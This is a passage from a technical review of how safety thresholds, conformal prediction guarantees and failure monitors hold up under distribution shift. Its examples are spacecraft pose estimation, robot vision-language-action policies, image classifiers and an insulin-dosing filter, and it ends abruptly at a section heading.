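In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained four versions of a deliberately simple pose estimator on 28,000 of the synthetic satellite images. The estimator is a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, with a small added head that outputs the pose. Dolgov trained only the head in two versions, and also the last stage of the pretrained network in the other two. One version in each pair used augmentation, which here means random changes to the brightness, contrast, glare, blur and noise of the training images. Dolgov trained every version three times with different random seeds.

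Dolgov then applied the conformal rule, with a 90% target, to each trained network's errors on 1,000 fresh synthetic images. The threshold for the rotation error defines a cone of orientations around the network's estimate. The table gives the share of images whose true orientation lay inside the cone, as a range over the three seeds.

| Version | Half-angle of cone | New synthetic images | Diffuse light | Harsh light |
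|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Head only, augmented | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage trained | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage trained, augmented | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The method worked as it should on new synthetic images. On photographs, the two versions with a trained last stage covered 21–38% of rotation errors in diffuse light and 9–15% in harsh light.

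The head-only versions kept more of their coverage because they were poor estimators already. Their cones contain 42–56% of all orientations, which is too wide to navigate by. Without augmentation, training the last stage cut the mean rotation error on synthetic images from 59° to 18°, and the threshold shrank with it. In harsh light the mean error fell only from 114° to 88°, compared with about 126° for random guessing. The network that was much more accurate on the calibration data therefore lost far more coverage. To regain 90% coverage in harsh light, the unaugmented version's cone would need a half-angle of about 160° and would contain 78% of all orientations.

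The position estimates have their own threshold, an error in metres that sets the radius of a sphere around the estimated position. For the unaugmented version with a trained last stage, the sphere contained the true position in 14–18% of the harsh-light images overall. Dolgov's averages over three seeds show that this coverage varied considerably with distance to the satellite.

| Distance to the satellite | New synthetic images | Diffuse light | Harsh light |
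|---|---|---|---|
| under 3.8 m | 92.9% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| 3.8–5.3 m | 95.0% | 39.1% | 23.1% |
| 5.3–6.7 m | 92.7% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| 6.7–8.3 m | 89.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| 8.3 m or more | 80.9% | 24.9% | 0.1% |

In harsh light, the estimated distance rises by only 0.11 to 0.33 m for each extra metre of true distance, so the network places far satellites much too close. An approaching spacecraft starts far away, where the sphere almost never contained the true position. Even when the error was measured as a fraction of the distance, coverage in harsh light fell from 35.0% in the nearest group to 0.2% in the farthest. Rotation coverage was low at every distance, at 7–12%.

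Dolgov used augmentation to try to prepare the network for real light. With the last stage trained, augmentation reduced the rotation error in diffuse light by about 15% for every seed. In harsh light, the error fell for two seeds and rose for the third. Dolgov's explanation is that augmentation imitates smooth changes in lighting, whereas direct light produces sharp highlights, cast shadows and saturated pixels. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Removing the blur and noise, which Dolgov had expected to help in harsh light, had no clear effect. In the head-only versions, augmentation helped more in harsh light than in diffuse light.

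Dolgov also used unlabelled photographs to update the averages and spreads by which the last stage rescales its internal signals. This reduced the mean rotation error by about 5° in diffuse light and 9° in harsh light. Coverage still reached only 24–40% in diffuse light and 11–20% in harsh light, because the errors remained far larger than on synthetic images and the threshold was unchanged.

### Silent failures and translated images

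Dolgov's estimator is a diagnostic baseline, too inaccurate for a real mission. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested a much more accurate network on the same photographs. It locates 11 known points of the satellite in the image and gives each location a probability $p_k$, which serves as its confidence. The score of an image is

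$$s = \max_k \; p_k \, \lVert y_k - q_k \rVert,$$

where $q_k$ is the estimated location of point $k$ and $y_k$ the true one. The score is high when the network is confident and wrong. A threshold $\tau$ then puts a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$ around each estimated point, and the pose set consists of all poses that place the 11 points inside their disks.

This method can fail in two ways. Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, so the set is empty and the spacecraft can reject the estimate. In a silent failure, the set contains some poses but not the true one, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

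Chenni and colleagues first calibrated on synthetic images. They then used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make the same kind of images look like the photographs, and calibrated again on the results. The table shows the percentage of photographs with each outcome.

| Light and target | Synthetic: covered | Synthetic: empty | Synthetic: silent failure | Translated: covered | Translated: empty | Translated: silent failure |
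|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse, 90% | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 93.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Diffuse, 80% | 31.2 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 92.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Diffuse, 70% | 10.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 92.1 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Harsh, 90% | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Harsh, 80% | 10.6 | 48.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Harsh, 70% | 1.5 | 72.4 | 26.0 | 87.9 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

Silent failures affected up to 43.5% of the photographs with synthetic calibration and at most 3.3% with translated images. The 3.3% came from a second translation network, DUNIT, in harsh light. Both figures are for a 70% target, which few engineers would choose for docking. At the more usual 90%, translation cut silent failures from 8.0% to 2.9% in diffuse light and from 18.1% to about 3% in harsh light.

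The loss of coverage under synthetic calibration depends heavily on the target. At a 95% target there was no loss, with coverage of 96.6% in diffuse light and 96.8% in harsh light. At a 90% target, coverage in harsh light was 31 points lower. An engineer who checked only the 95% threshold could have concluded that calibration on synthetic images transfers well to photographs.

These figures also show how loose the total variation bound can be. In harsh light, coverage at the 70% target was 1.5%, so the distance between the synthetic and real score distributions must be about 0.68 or more. At the 95% target, the bound could therefore guarantee at most about 27% coverage, but measured coverage was 96.8%.

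Translation helps because an image's pose label depends on geometry, while the translation network changes mostly texture and light. If the satellite's outline stays in place, the old label remains correct, and the engineer has a labelled image that resembles a photograph without measuring a pose in orbit. The total variation bound then applies with the translated scores in place of the synthetic ones. Translation works if the pose network makes similar errors on translated images and real photographs, even if a person could tell them apart.

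That condition also rules out a formal guarantee, because computing the distance between translated and real scores requires the true poses in real photographs, which the mission lacks. On SPEED+ the match was poor. When the target fell from 90% to 70%, coverage in diffuse light fell only from 93.6% to 92.1%; if the distributions had matched, it would have fallen to about 70%. Most translated images evidently scored higher than most photographs, perhaps because the translation saturated parts of the satellite and made its points harder to locate. Coverage recovered largely because these higher scores made the thresholds more cautious. A few photographs on which the network failed badly still scored above every threshold tried, and at the 95% target, coverage was slightly too low, at 94.5% and 93.7% with CycleGAN.

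The larger thresholds also made the answers vaguer. In example photographs at the 90% target, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to 86–111. With CycleGAN, the median position error of the average pose across the diffuse-light photographs rose from 2.6 cm to 11.8 cm. The test was also favourable, because every photograph in SPEED+ served as a test image and the translation networks had therefore trained on the test images, though without their labels. A real mission might have only a few photographs of a mock-up, under light that differs from the light in orbit.

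### "The guarantee itself is intact"

Dolgov writes of the collapse in coverage: "The guarantee itself is intact, and what broke is exchangeability." This is mathematically correct, since a case that breaks a theorem's assumption can't refute the theorem. The distinction also helps with diagnosis. Coverage of about 90% on new synthetic images shows that the code and calibration were sound, so the engineer should look for the cause in the difference between synthetic and real images.

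The theorem cannot support a safety claim when its assumption is false, because it then sets no lower limit on coverage. It also provides no way to detect that the assumption is false. The docking spacecraft needs the true pose to lie inside the region about 90% of the time, but in harsh light it lay there 9–15% of the time. The engineers know before launch that the assumption is false, because they calibrate on rendered images and fly with a camera. An accurate label for the threshold would be "90% on images from this renderer". Shortening that to "90%" adds a claim about real light that the theorem does not support.

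### When a shift causes false alarms and when it causes silent misses

The effect of a rise in scores depends on whether the system can compute the score while it runs. SelfOracle can compute its reconstruction error for every frame. When rain or snow raises that error in harmless driving, the monitor gives false alarms, which annoy the driver but reveal that something has changed. A system can't compute its pose error while it runs, because that requires the true pose. When harsh light raises the error above its threshold, there is no alarm, and the controller keeps relying on a region that no longer contains the satellite.

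Chenni and colleagues' disks fall between these cases, because their radius depends on the network's confidence. If confidence fell in proportion to the growth in errors, the score would stay the same and the disks would widen automatically. Coverage fell because confidence did not fall enough. Some of the resulting failures were still visible, because the disks did not all overlap and left an empty set.

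For a monitor that can compute its score, the direction of the shift matters. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 0 for safe cases and 3 for dangerous ones, and the alarm level is 1.645.

| Change in conditions | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 1% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 36% |
| Only dangerous scores fall, by 2 | 5% | 74% |

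All scores might fall in fog if blank grey images are easier for an autoencoder to rebuild than sharp ones. The operator would notice fewer false alarms and might take this as an improvement, even though the miss rate had quadrupled. In the last row, coverage of safe cases is still exactly 95%, so the false alarm rate is unchanged and no check on safe driving alone could reveal the problem.

Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which the distribution of images does not change either. A robot starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera now mirrors the image, so it still shows "left" with probability 0.7. Any score computed from that first image alone has the same distribution as before, so the total variation distance is zero and coverage is unchanged. Yet the robot is now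 wrong about its position every time. The error becomes detectable only when the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

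## How to test a threshold on conditions it was not set on

A threshold protects people only if the score it applies to tends to be high when the controller is about to do harm. Many scores instead measure how unfamiliar the conditions are, on the assumption that harm comes mostly from unfamiliar conditions. That assumption is often reasonable, but only runs in new conditions can confirm it, and it is easy to set up those runs so that a poor threshold looks good.

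### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied monitors for networks that classify small images. They counted an image as unsafe if the network labelled it wrongly, whether or not it resembled the training images. On one of their three datasets, the networks mislabelled 27% of the ordinary test images, even though these came from the same source as the training data. Conversely, a network may correctly label a blurred or brightened photograph that is unlike the training images.

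The stakes are higher with robots. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They are attractive mainly because they can attempt tasks that were not in their training data. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure alarm of the same name, they succeed in about 30–60% of such attempts. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would stop all of these successful runs.

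Controllers also often behave dangerously in familiar conditions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, without adding any disturbance. Fifteen of them completed more than 90% of their runs but broke at least one safety limit in 18–28% of runs, for example by pressing on something with more than 200 N or shoving aside an object unrelated to the task. A measure of unfamiliarity would probably have stayed low in these runs.

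### Designing the test

In the basic test, engineers set the threshold in the old conditions, freeze it, run the controller in new conditions, and count false alarms and misses. They also have to freeze everything that determines the threshold, such as the network behind the score, the smoothing window and the allowed false alarm rate. Dang and colleagues point out that several studies tune a monitor on half of the data from a new condition and test it on the other half. This shows how the monitor would do if its engineers already had examples from that condition. Trying fifteen alarm levels on the new runs and reporting the best one has a similar flaw, because the level is chosen using data from the new conditions.

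The new runs should also come from conditions, such as tasks, buildings, patients or road surfaces, that are entirely absent from the calibration data. Suppose a team has 50 runs of each of ten tasks and picks 150 runs at random for testing. Nearly every task will then appear in both the calibration and test data, so the test will measure how well the threshold works on new runs of old tasks, which the rank argument already covers. To learn about new tasks, the team has to set aside all 50 runs of, say, three tasks. The 150 test runs then include only three new tasks, and the result can depend heavily on which three they are, so the team should repeat the test with other splits.

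If the threshold fails on a new task, the team can't tell why, because the objects, the layout and the instruction all changed at once. A one-factor sweep changes one thing and leaves the rest at its default. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, did this for robot policies with 268 settings of 33 attributes, grouped into 11 factors such as camera, lighting and background. They tried each setting on 18 simulated scenarios with the two policies that had done best without disturbance. They kept a setting only if it altered the simulation, left the task physically possible, and preserved the instruction and the definition of success. The last two checks prevent an impossible task from being counted as a failure of the policy.

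Sweeps of one factor at a time don't show what happens when several things change together. Xiao and colleagues also combined disturbances of three kinds: to the image, to the spatial layout and to the execution of movements. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 by the share of its undisturbed performance that it kept. The average score across 12 policies fell from 16.5 with one kind of disturbance to 2.9 with all three. These cases are harder than typical ones, because the selection procedure favoured combinations that badly hurt both reference policies. Training on one-factor data raised one policy's score under a chosen combination by only 10.9 points on held-out scenarios, compared with 31.8 points for training aimed at that combination.

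Xiao and colleagues measured task success and did not test alarms, but a calculation shows why alarms also need to be tested under combined conditions. Suppose safe scores follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 1.645, so the false alarm rate is 5%. Suppose also that darkness and clutter each raise every score by 0.8. Either one alone increases the false alarm rate by 15 points, to 20%. If their effects on the score add up, the two together increase the rate by 43 points, to 48%. Someone who tested each condition separately and added the two increases to the original 5% would have predicted about 35%.

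Eleven factors give 55 pairs and 165 triples, before counting the different settings of each factor. No team can run them all on a real robot, so choosing which combinations to test is a separate problem, which is part of measuring condition coverage.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by the area under its ROC curve. To draw the curve, they move the threshold through all possible values and plot the share of failures caught against the share of safe runs flagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how well any particular threshold works.

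In the following example, an engineer uses four safe runs and four failed ones to set the threshold at 5, and then the conditions change.

| Condition | Scores of safe runs | Scores of failed runs | Area under ROC curve | Safe runs flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All scores rise by 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
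| All scores halve | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The ranking is perfect in every row, but at the frozen threshold the monitor stops every safe run when scores rise and misses every failure when they halve. A threshold of 10 would work well in the first case and 2.5 in the second, but the engineer could find these values only with scores from the new condition.

The same is true of the normally distributed safe and dangerous scores from the previous section. The area under their ROC curve stays at 0.98 when all scores rise or fall by 1, even though, with the threshold fixed, the rise leads to 26% false alarms and the fall to 36% misses.

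Pooling conditions reveals part of the problem. If we pool the first two rows of the table, the area drops to 0.875 because some safe runs from the new condition score as high as failed runs from the old one. Many readers would still consider a monitor with that area good. A more useful report would give the area for each condition, the pooled area, and the false alarms and misses at the frozen threshold.

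The area under the ROC curve is more useful for detecting a bad score than for confirming that a threshold works. When the area is near 0.5 in a new condition, the score barely separates failed runs from safe ones, and moving the threshold will usually not help much.

### Tuning with and without the coming threat

The 2024 experiment by Dang and colleagues is now a piece of history, on classifiers that steer nothing. But it compares ways of choosing a threshold for new conditions unusually systematically. They trained no new robots or cars. They took three image datasets, two kinds of network and four kinds of monitor, which makes 24 monitors, and exposed each to nine threats:

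- images of things that belong to none of the network's classes, from three other datasets
- images that were too bright, coarsely pixelated or blurred
- images with small alterations computed to cause errors, by three methods of attack

For each threat, the threshold was tuned separately on four sets of images. The first contained only ordinary images from the network's own dataset. The second added examples of the target threat, the third added examples of the eight other threats instead, and the fourth added examples of all nine. The test images were always a held-out half of the ordinary images and a held-out half of the target threat's images.

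Their initial tuning rule was to maximise F1, and it went wrong in a way that matters for reading later results. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. The reason is that F1 gives a generous mark to a monitor that always raises an alarm. If a share $p$ of the cases is dangerous, such a monitor has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

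With $p = 0.8$, the constant alarm gets an F1 of 0.89. To address this, Dang and colleagues tried balancing the numbers of right and wrong predictions before computing F1 and, separately, using the geometric mean of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, so a constant alarm has a specificity of zero and therefore a geometric mean of zero.

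Thresholds performed best when the tuning set contained only ordinary images and the upcoming threat. Adding the eight other threats made the thresholds worse. With those eight in the set, including the upcoming threat made no detectable difference, probably because the others outweighed it.

For an engineer who doesn't know what is coming, the relevant comparison is between ordinary images alone and ordinary images with unrelated threats. Adding the unrelated threats helped when the threshold was tuned with balanced F1 but hurt when it was tuned with the geometric mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each, ordinary images alone did better judged by the geometric mean, and there was no significant difference by F1. They therefore recommend ordinary images alone, tuned with the geometric mean.

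One of their examples suggests why setting a threshold on varied threats can make it worse. The new threat was an attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the monitor measured how far an image's representation inside the network lies from those of the training images. The eight other threats included very odd-looking images that the network still labelled correctly, which gave correct predictions a long tail of high scores. They also included barely altered images that fooled the network, which gave errors a long tail of low scores. Neither tail was typical of the pixel attack, but both affected the threshold. Balanced F1 puts more weight on catching errors, so choosing the threshold by this measure moved it down towards the low-scoring errors. Choosing it by the geometric mean set it too high, to avoid rejecting the odd but correct images.

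The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions did worse than the geometric mean on both overall measures for all four tuning sets. It rejected fewer correct predictions but let through more errors.

The statistical tests compare ranks over 216 cases, so they show which tuning set tends to do better but not by how much. The cases also come from only six networks and share many images, so they are less independent than the tests assume. The main finding still makes sense, because a threshold tuned on examples of the threat it will face has an advantage that engineers usually can't have in practice. Studies that tune this way will overestimate how well a monitor handles unexpected threats.

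### Robot alarms on unseen tasks

*SAFE* bases its alarm on a failure score rather than on how unfamiliar the situation is. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, computes the score from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The hope is that failure looks similar inside the model whatever the task, so that the activity when a robot has dropped a pot resembles the activity when it has lost its grip on a mug. The alarm threshold is a time-varying band calibrated on successful runs.

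The test held out whole tasks. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks from the LIBERO collection, the detector learned from seven tasks and the other three were kept unseen, using three different random splits. Across four combinations of policy and simulator, the simpler version of the detector had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen tasks.

Methods based on distance from recorded runs lost more on unseen tasks. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.80 on seen tasks and 0.67 on unseen ones. In SimplerEnv, which simulates two existing robot set-ups, it fell from 0.88 to 0.53. Distance from the recordings is a good sign of trouble on a familiar task, but it hardly separated failures from successes on a new one, as one would expect if both were far from the recordings.

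These figures suggest that the ranking of runs largely holds when the task changes, but they don't show where to set the alarm level. The guarantee behind the band does not cover runs of a new task. There is also a smaller flaw on the seen tasks, because the same held-out runs were used both to choose between versions of the detector and to set the band. The rank argument holds only if the score is fixed before those runs are used.

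In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) set a harder test on LIBERO-10, with three seen tasks and seven unseen. They ran each policy 50 times per task, trained on 60% of the runs of the seen tasks, and kept all 350 runs of the unseen tasks for testing. They also labelled when each failure began, whereas SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as failure, even early on when the robot is still doing fine. To save labour, they first trained their detector on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as jerky or inconsistent movements, and then had people label only the 15% of runs on which the detector was least certain.

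The table gives the area under the ROC curve for whole runs, for the version of each detector that uses the same simple network.

| Policy | SAFE, seven seen tasks: seen / unseen | SAFE, three seen tasks: seen / unseen | FailureSpot, three seen tasks: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| π0 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| π0-FAST | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.83 |

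SAFE did worse on unseen tasks for all three policies when there were fewer seen tasks. The smaller number of tasks is a likely reason, but the two studies also used different runs and labels, which may explain part of the difference. FailureSpot did clearly better on π0 and π0-FAST. On OpenVLA, its ranking of whole runs was no better than chance, even on seen tasks, so no choice of threshold would have helped.

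A score that tracks failure in one policy may not track it in another. Ma and colleagues also tested the detector after training it on the automatic signs alone. On unseen tasks, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for π0-FAST but only 0.30 for π0. An area below 0.5 means that failed runs usually scored lower than successful ones. The detector responds to large, inconsistent movements, and π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about when it fails. π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, and such steady, consistent movement scores low. An engineer who validated this score on π0-FAST and then used it on π0 would have had a monitor that tended to flag successful runs instead of failed ones.

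Ma and colleagues also set the band on successful runs from seen tasks at 15 nominal false alarm rates, from 2% to 90%. For each rate, they plotted the average of the share of failing moments caught and the share of normal moments left alone on the unseen tasks. At the rate where this average was highest, their detector's average alarm time was earlier than the average start of failure. But they used the unseen tasks to identify that rate, so the result shows only that one of the 15 rates worked well. A frozen test would have fixed one rate in advance and reported the results at that rate. Comparing average times also does not show how many individual runs got their warning too late.

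### Adding disturbed runs

An obvious way to prepare a detector for clutter is to include clutter in its data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE in *SAFECAST*. They added distracting objects, changed backgrounds or reworded instructions, and ran the policy again under each change. They put the resulting runs into the training data for the score, the calibration data for the band, or both, then tested the detectors in simulation and on a real robot arm. The test conditions included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions.

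The table compares SAFE and SAFECAST with a baseline that always predicts failure. The comparison uses average F1 and an area under the ROC curve, both computed from nine nominal false alarm rates between 10% and 90%.

| Test | F1, always predict failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
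| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both measures in all four tests. On the real robot with π0, however, always predicting failure got a much higher F1 than either of them. By the formula above, an F1 of 0.73 for this constant alarm means that about 58% of the test runs failed. When failures are that common, a monitor that flags every run misses no failures and is right more often than not, but it is useless because the robot would never finish a task. Since a useless monitor can score 0.73 on that robot, an F1 of 0.54 there is weak evidence of a working one. In simulation with OpenVLA, where about 71% of runs failed, even an F1 of 0.87 is only 0.04 above the constant alarm's.

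The areas should be read differently from those in the SAFE and FailureSpot tests. An ordinary ROC curve extends from no alarms to an alarm on every run, but Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the area only under the part of the curve that their nine alarm levels covered. A constant alarm produces a single point, so its area is 0 instead of the usual 0.5, and an area below 0.5 does not mean "worse than chance".

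This measure also rewards detectors whose false alarm rates spread widely. A detector that catches every failure while its false alarm rate runs from 10% to 40% has an area of 0.30. One that catches only 60% of failures at every level while its false alarm rate runs from 10% to 90% has an area of 0.48, although an engineer would prefer the first. Random scores would get about 0.40 if their false alarm rates matched the nine nominal rates. Both detectors tested on the real robot with π0 got less than that, but their false alarm rates may have covered a narrower range, so we can't tell from the area alone whether they did better than random.

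Rajaprakash and colleagues also separated the effects of changing the score and changing the threshold. On the real robot with π0, using the disturbed runs only to calibrate the threshold raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45. Using them only for training raised it to 0.58, and using them for both raised it to 0.54. Training also helped F1 more than calibration in the other three tests. One of these used π0-FAST, which the discussion in *SAFECAST* describes as benefiting more from calibration. For these robots, improving the score seems to have mattered more than improving the threshold.

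These gains are consistent with the finding of Dang and colleagues that unrelated threats did not reliably help, because the disturbed runs contained clutter, new objects and reworded instructions, much like the test conditions. Using these runs therefore resembles tuning with access to the threat the system will face, which also helped the image classifiers. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that performance may still degrade under disturbances outside their set, and that the method does not restore exchangeability.

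The study also had little real-robot data. For π0, the calibration set had 14 successful runs in ordinary conditions and 9 in disturbed ones. The study repeated its analysis with 30 random seeds, which reduces the noise from training and sampling but adds no new conditions.

### When the definition of harm is itself a threshold

All three robot alarms predict whether a run will fail, not whether it will do harm. Fan and colleagues checked both successful and failed runs against safety limits. In the 18,000 runs for which they compare the two, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, against 22% of successful ones. But successful runs were far more common, so they made up about two thirds of the runs that broke a limit, and a perfect failure alarm would not have gone off in any of them.

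The limits apply to physical quantities and come from standards, hardware data and rules of thumb. By default, contact force must stay below 200 N, the movement of objects that are not part of the task below 5 mm, the tilt of an object in transport below 15°, and the torque at any joint below 87 N·m. Other rules prohibit a slipping grasp and the arm hitting itself. Some limits do not apply to certain tasks. For example, there is no tilt limit for putting a bottle into a wine rack, because the task requires tilting it.

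Fan and colleagues then rescored the same runs with other limits. The robots' behaviour is identical in every row of the next table, so any differences come from the thresholds. LIBERO has four groups of tasks, and RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen, adds a fifth. Kendall's τ compares the safety ranking of policies with the default ranking. It is the share of pairs of policies that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged over the five groups.

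| Limits | Safe runs, LIBERO | Safe runs, RoboCasa-365 | Kendall's τ | Groups with the same safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78.1% | 49.1% | – | – |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Displacement 10 mm | 80.3% | 49.2% | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |
| Displacement 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% | 0.66 | 4 of 5 |
| Tilt 20° | 78.7% | 50.1% | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |
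| Tilt 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |
| Torque 176 N·m | 78.1% | 49.1% | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| All relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, 176 N·m) | 94.9% | 81.8% | 0.44 | 0 of 5 |

The force limit matters most. Raising it from 100 N to 500 N nearly triples the share of safe runs in the kitchen. Halving the default limit gives a τ of 0.55, so more than a fifth of policy pairs swap places, ties aside. Raising the limit to 500 N changes the safest policy in all five groups, although a new tie for first place also counts as a change.

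Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings hold up under moderate changes to the limits, because τ averaged 0.84 over three safety measures and the top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. But both figures include 33 comparisons in which the new limit did not change any policy's result, which raises them. Torque, for example, never came near its limit. In the other 57 comparisons, the average τ was 0.75 and the top policy stayed the same in 39. The broad order of robots is therefore somewhat reliable, but choosing the best one also requires knowing how hard the robot may press. An absolute figure, such as "safe in 80% of runs", changes with each force limit.

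How long a robot exceeds a limit also matters. In LIBERO, the longest breach of the force limit in a typical violating run lasted a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only breaches lasting at least two steps, force violations fell by 64% in LIBERO and 30% in RoboCasa-365. This lowered the share of unsafe runs for the fifteen most successful LIBERO policies from 18–28% to 10–22%.

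In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. Either no policy had learned to do the task gently, or the limits are wrong for it, and we can't tell which from the violation rate.

Fan and colleagues took the 200 N figure from a technical specification that limits the force between robots and human bodies, then applied it to furniture and crockery in a simulator. The simulator computes contact forces only once per time step, which smooths out short impacts, so the peak forces depend partly on the software. A real arm making the same movement could therefore register a different force, and Fan and colleagues say the limits would need recalibration before anyone uses them on hardware. In a small pilot with a real arm, they checked two kinds of limit from video and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

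## Thresholds inside a control loop

In most of the tests above, the monitor's output did not affect the system. In use, controllers, alarms and filters all change what the sensors record next. If a driving network steers slightly left, it computes its next steering angle from an image taken slightly further left. A threshold that works on single frames can therefore fail over a whole run.

### From single frames to a whole run

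Suppose a robot arm works beside a person for ten minutes, and a monitor checks every camera frame for a hand within reach. At 10 frames a second, that makes 6,000 frames. If the hand is always there, the monitor misses it in 0.1% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.999^{6000} \approx 0.998.$$

Real misses are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike. If glare hides the hand for six seconds at a time, misses come in blocks of 60 frames. The run then has only 100 independent blocks, and the chance of at least one miss drops to 9.5%. If the colour of the person's glove determined whether the hand was missed throughout the run, the chance would be 0.1%.

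All three cases average 6 missed frames per run. Correlation concentrates the misses in fewer runs, where they form longer streaks. If the arm does harm only after ten missed frames in a row, independent misses will practically never cause harm, but the 60-frame blocks will in 9.5% of runs. An engineer who knows only the frame-level rate can't tell these cases apart and has to test whole runs.

These calculations leave out feedback. A car moving at 20 m/s whose network misjudges its heading by half a degree, well within an error threshold of one degree, drifts sideways by about 0.17 m every second. The car stays near the middle of its lane if the error keeps changing sign, but if the sign stays the same and nothing else corrects the error, the car is 1.7 m off after ten seconds, even though every frame was within the threshold. By then the camera shows views that a careful human driver never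 recorded, so the error may grow.

Corrections can also cause harm by changing the readings that trigger later corrections. Kwon and colleagues tested a rule-based filter on their simulated diabetes patients, overriding doses at fixed levels of glucose and active insulin. High glucose triggered a large insulin dose, which could push glucose too low. That triggered a meal, which raised glucose again. Each correction suited the current reading, but together they made glucose swing widely, and patients often did worse than with no filter.

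### The limit and the margin before it

The safety margin a controller needs can change even when the physical limit stays fixed. For example, a car needs far more room to stop before a wall on ice than on dry tarmac. The margin depends on how quickly the state can change, how soon an intervention takes effect and how wrong the predictions can be.

The main filter in the diabetes study has a threshold of 80 mg/dL for low blood glucose, which is above the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL used for every patient. The filter takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every available meal size, and predicts the glucose curve for each pair. It then makes the policy less likely to choose any pair whose predicted glucose falls below 80. A second threshold does the same for high glucose.

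The 10 mg/dL margin between the limit and the threshold is meant to absorb prediction error. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-a$, the predictor overestimates glucose by no more than $\varepsilon$ throughout the forecast. If the filter's threshold is $70 + \varepsilon$, an action that passes keeps real glucose at 70 or above, also with probability at least $1-a$. This holds because predicted glucose stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$ and real glucose is at most $\varepsilon$ lower.

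Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL over two-hour forecasts, rather than measuring $\varepsilon$ for a chosen probability. If the errors were normal with mean zero, the predictor would overestimate by more than 10 mg/dL about 1.2% of the time at any one step. A two-hour forecast has 24 steps, so the chance of at least one such error would be 1.2% if the errors were perfectly correlated and 25% if they were independent. The theorem also covers only one decision at a time, and a patient faces 288 a day.

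The proof also requires the error bound to hold in each situation where the filter is applied. A bound that holds only on average over recorded days is weaker, because the filter passes actions with high predicted glucose, and overestimates are more common among those predictions than among predictions overall.

The filter also has gaps by design. It lowers the probability of a risky action but never to zero. It turns off its forecast check while glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that includes the clinical limit, because small amounts of noise there made it over-correct. The simulator itself still blocks insulin below 70. Below 60, the filter blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates.

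### What the filter recovered in unseen patients

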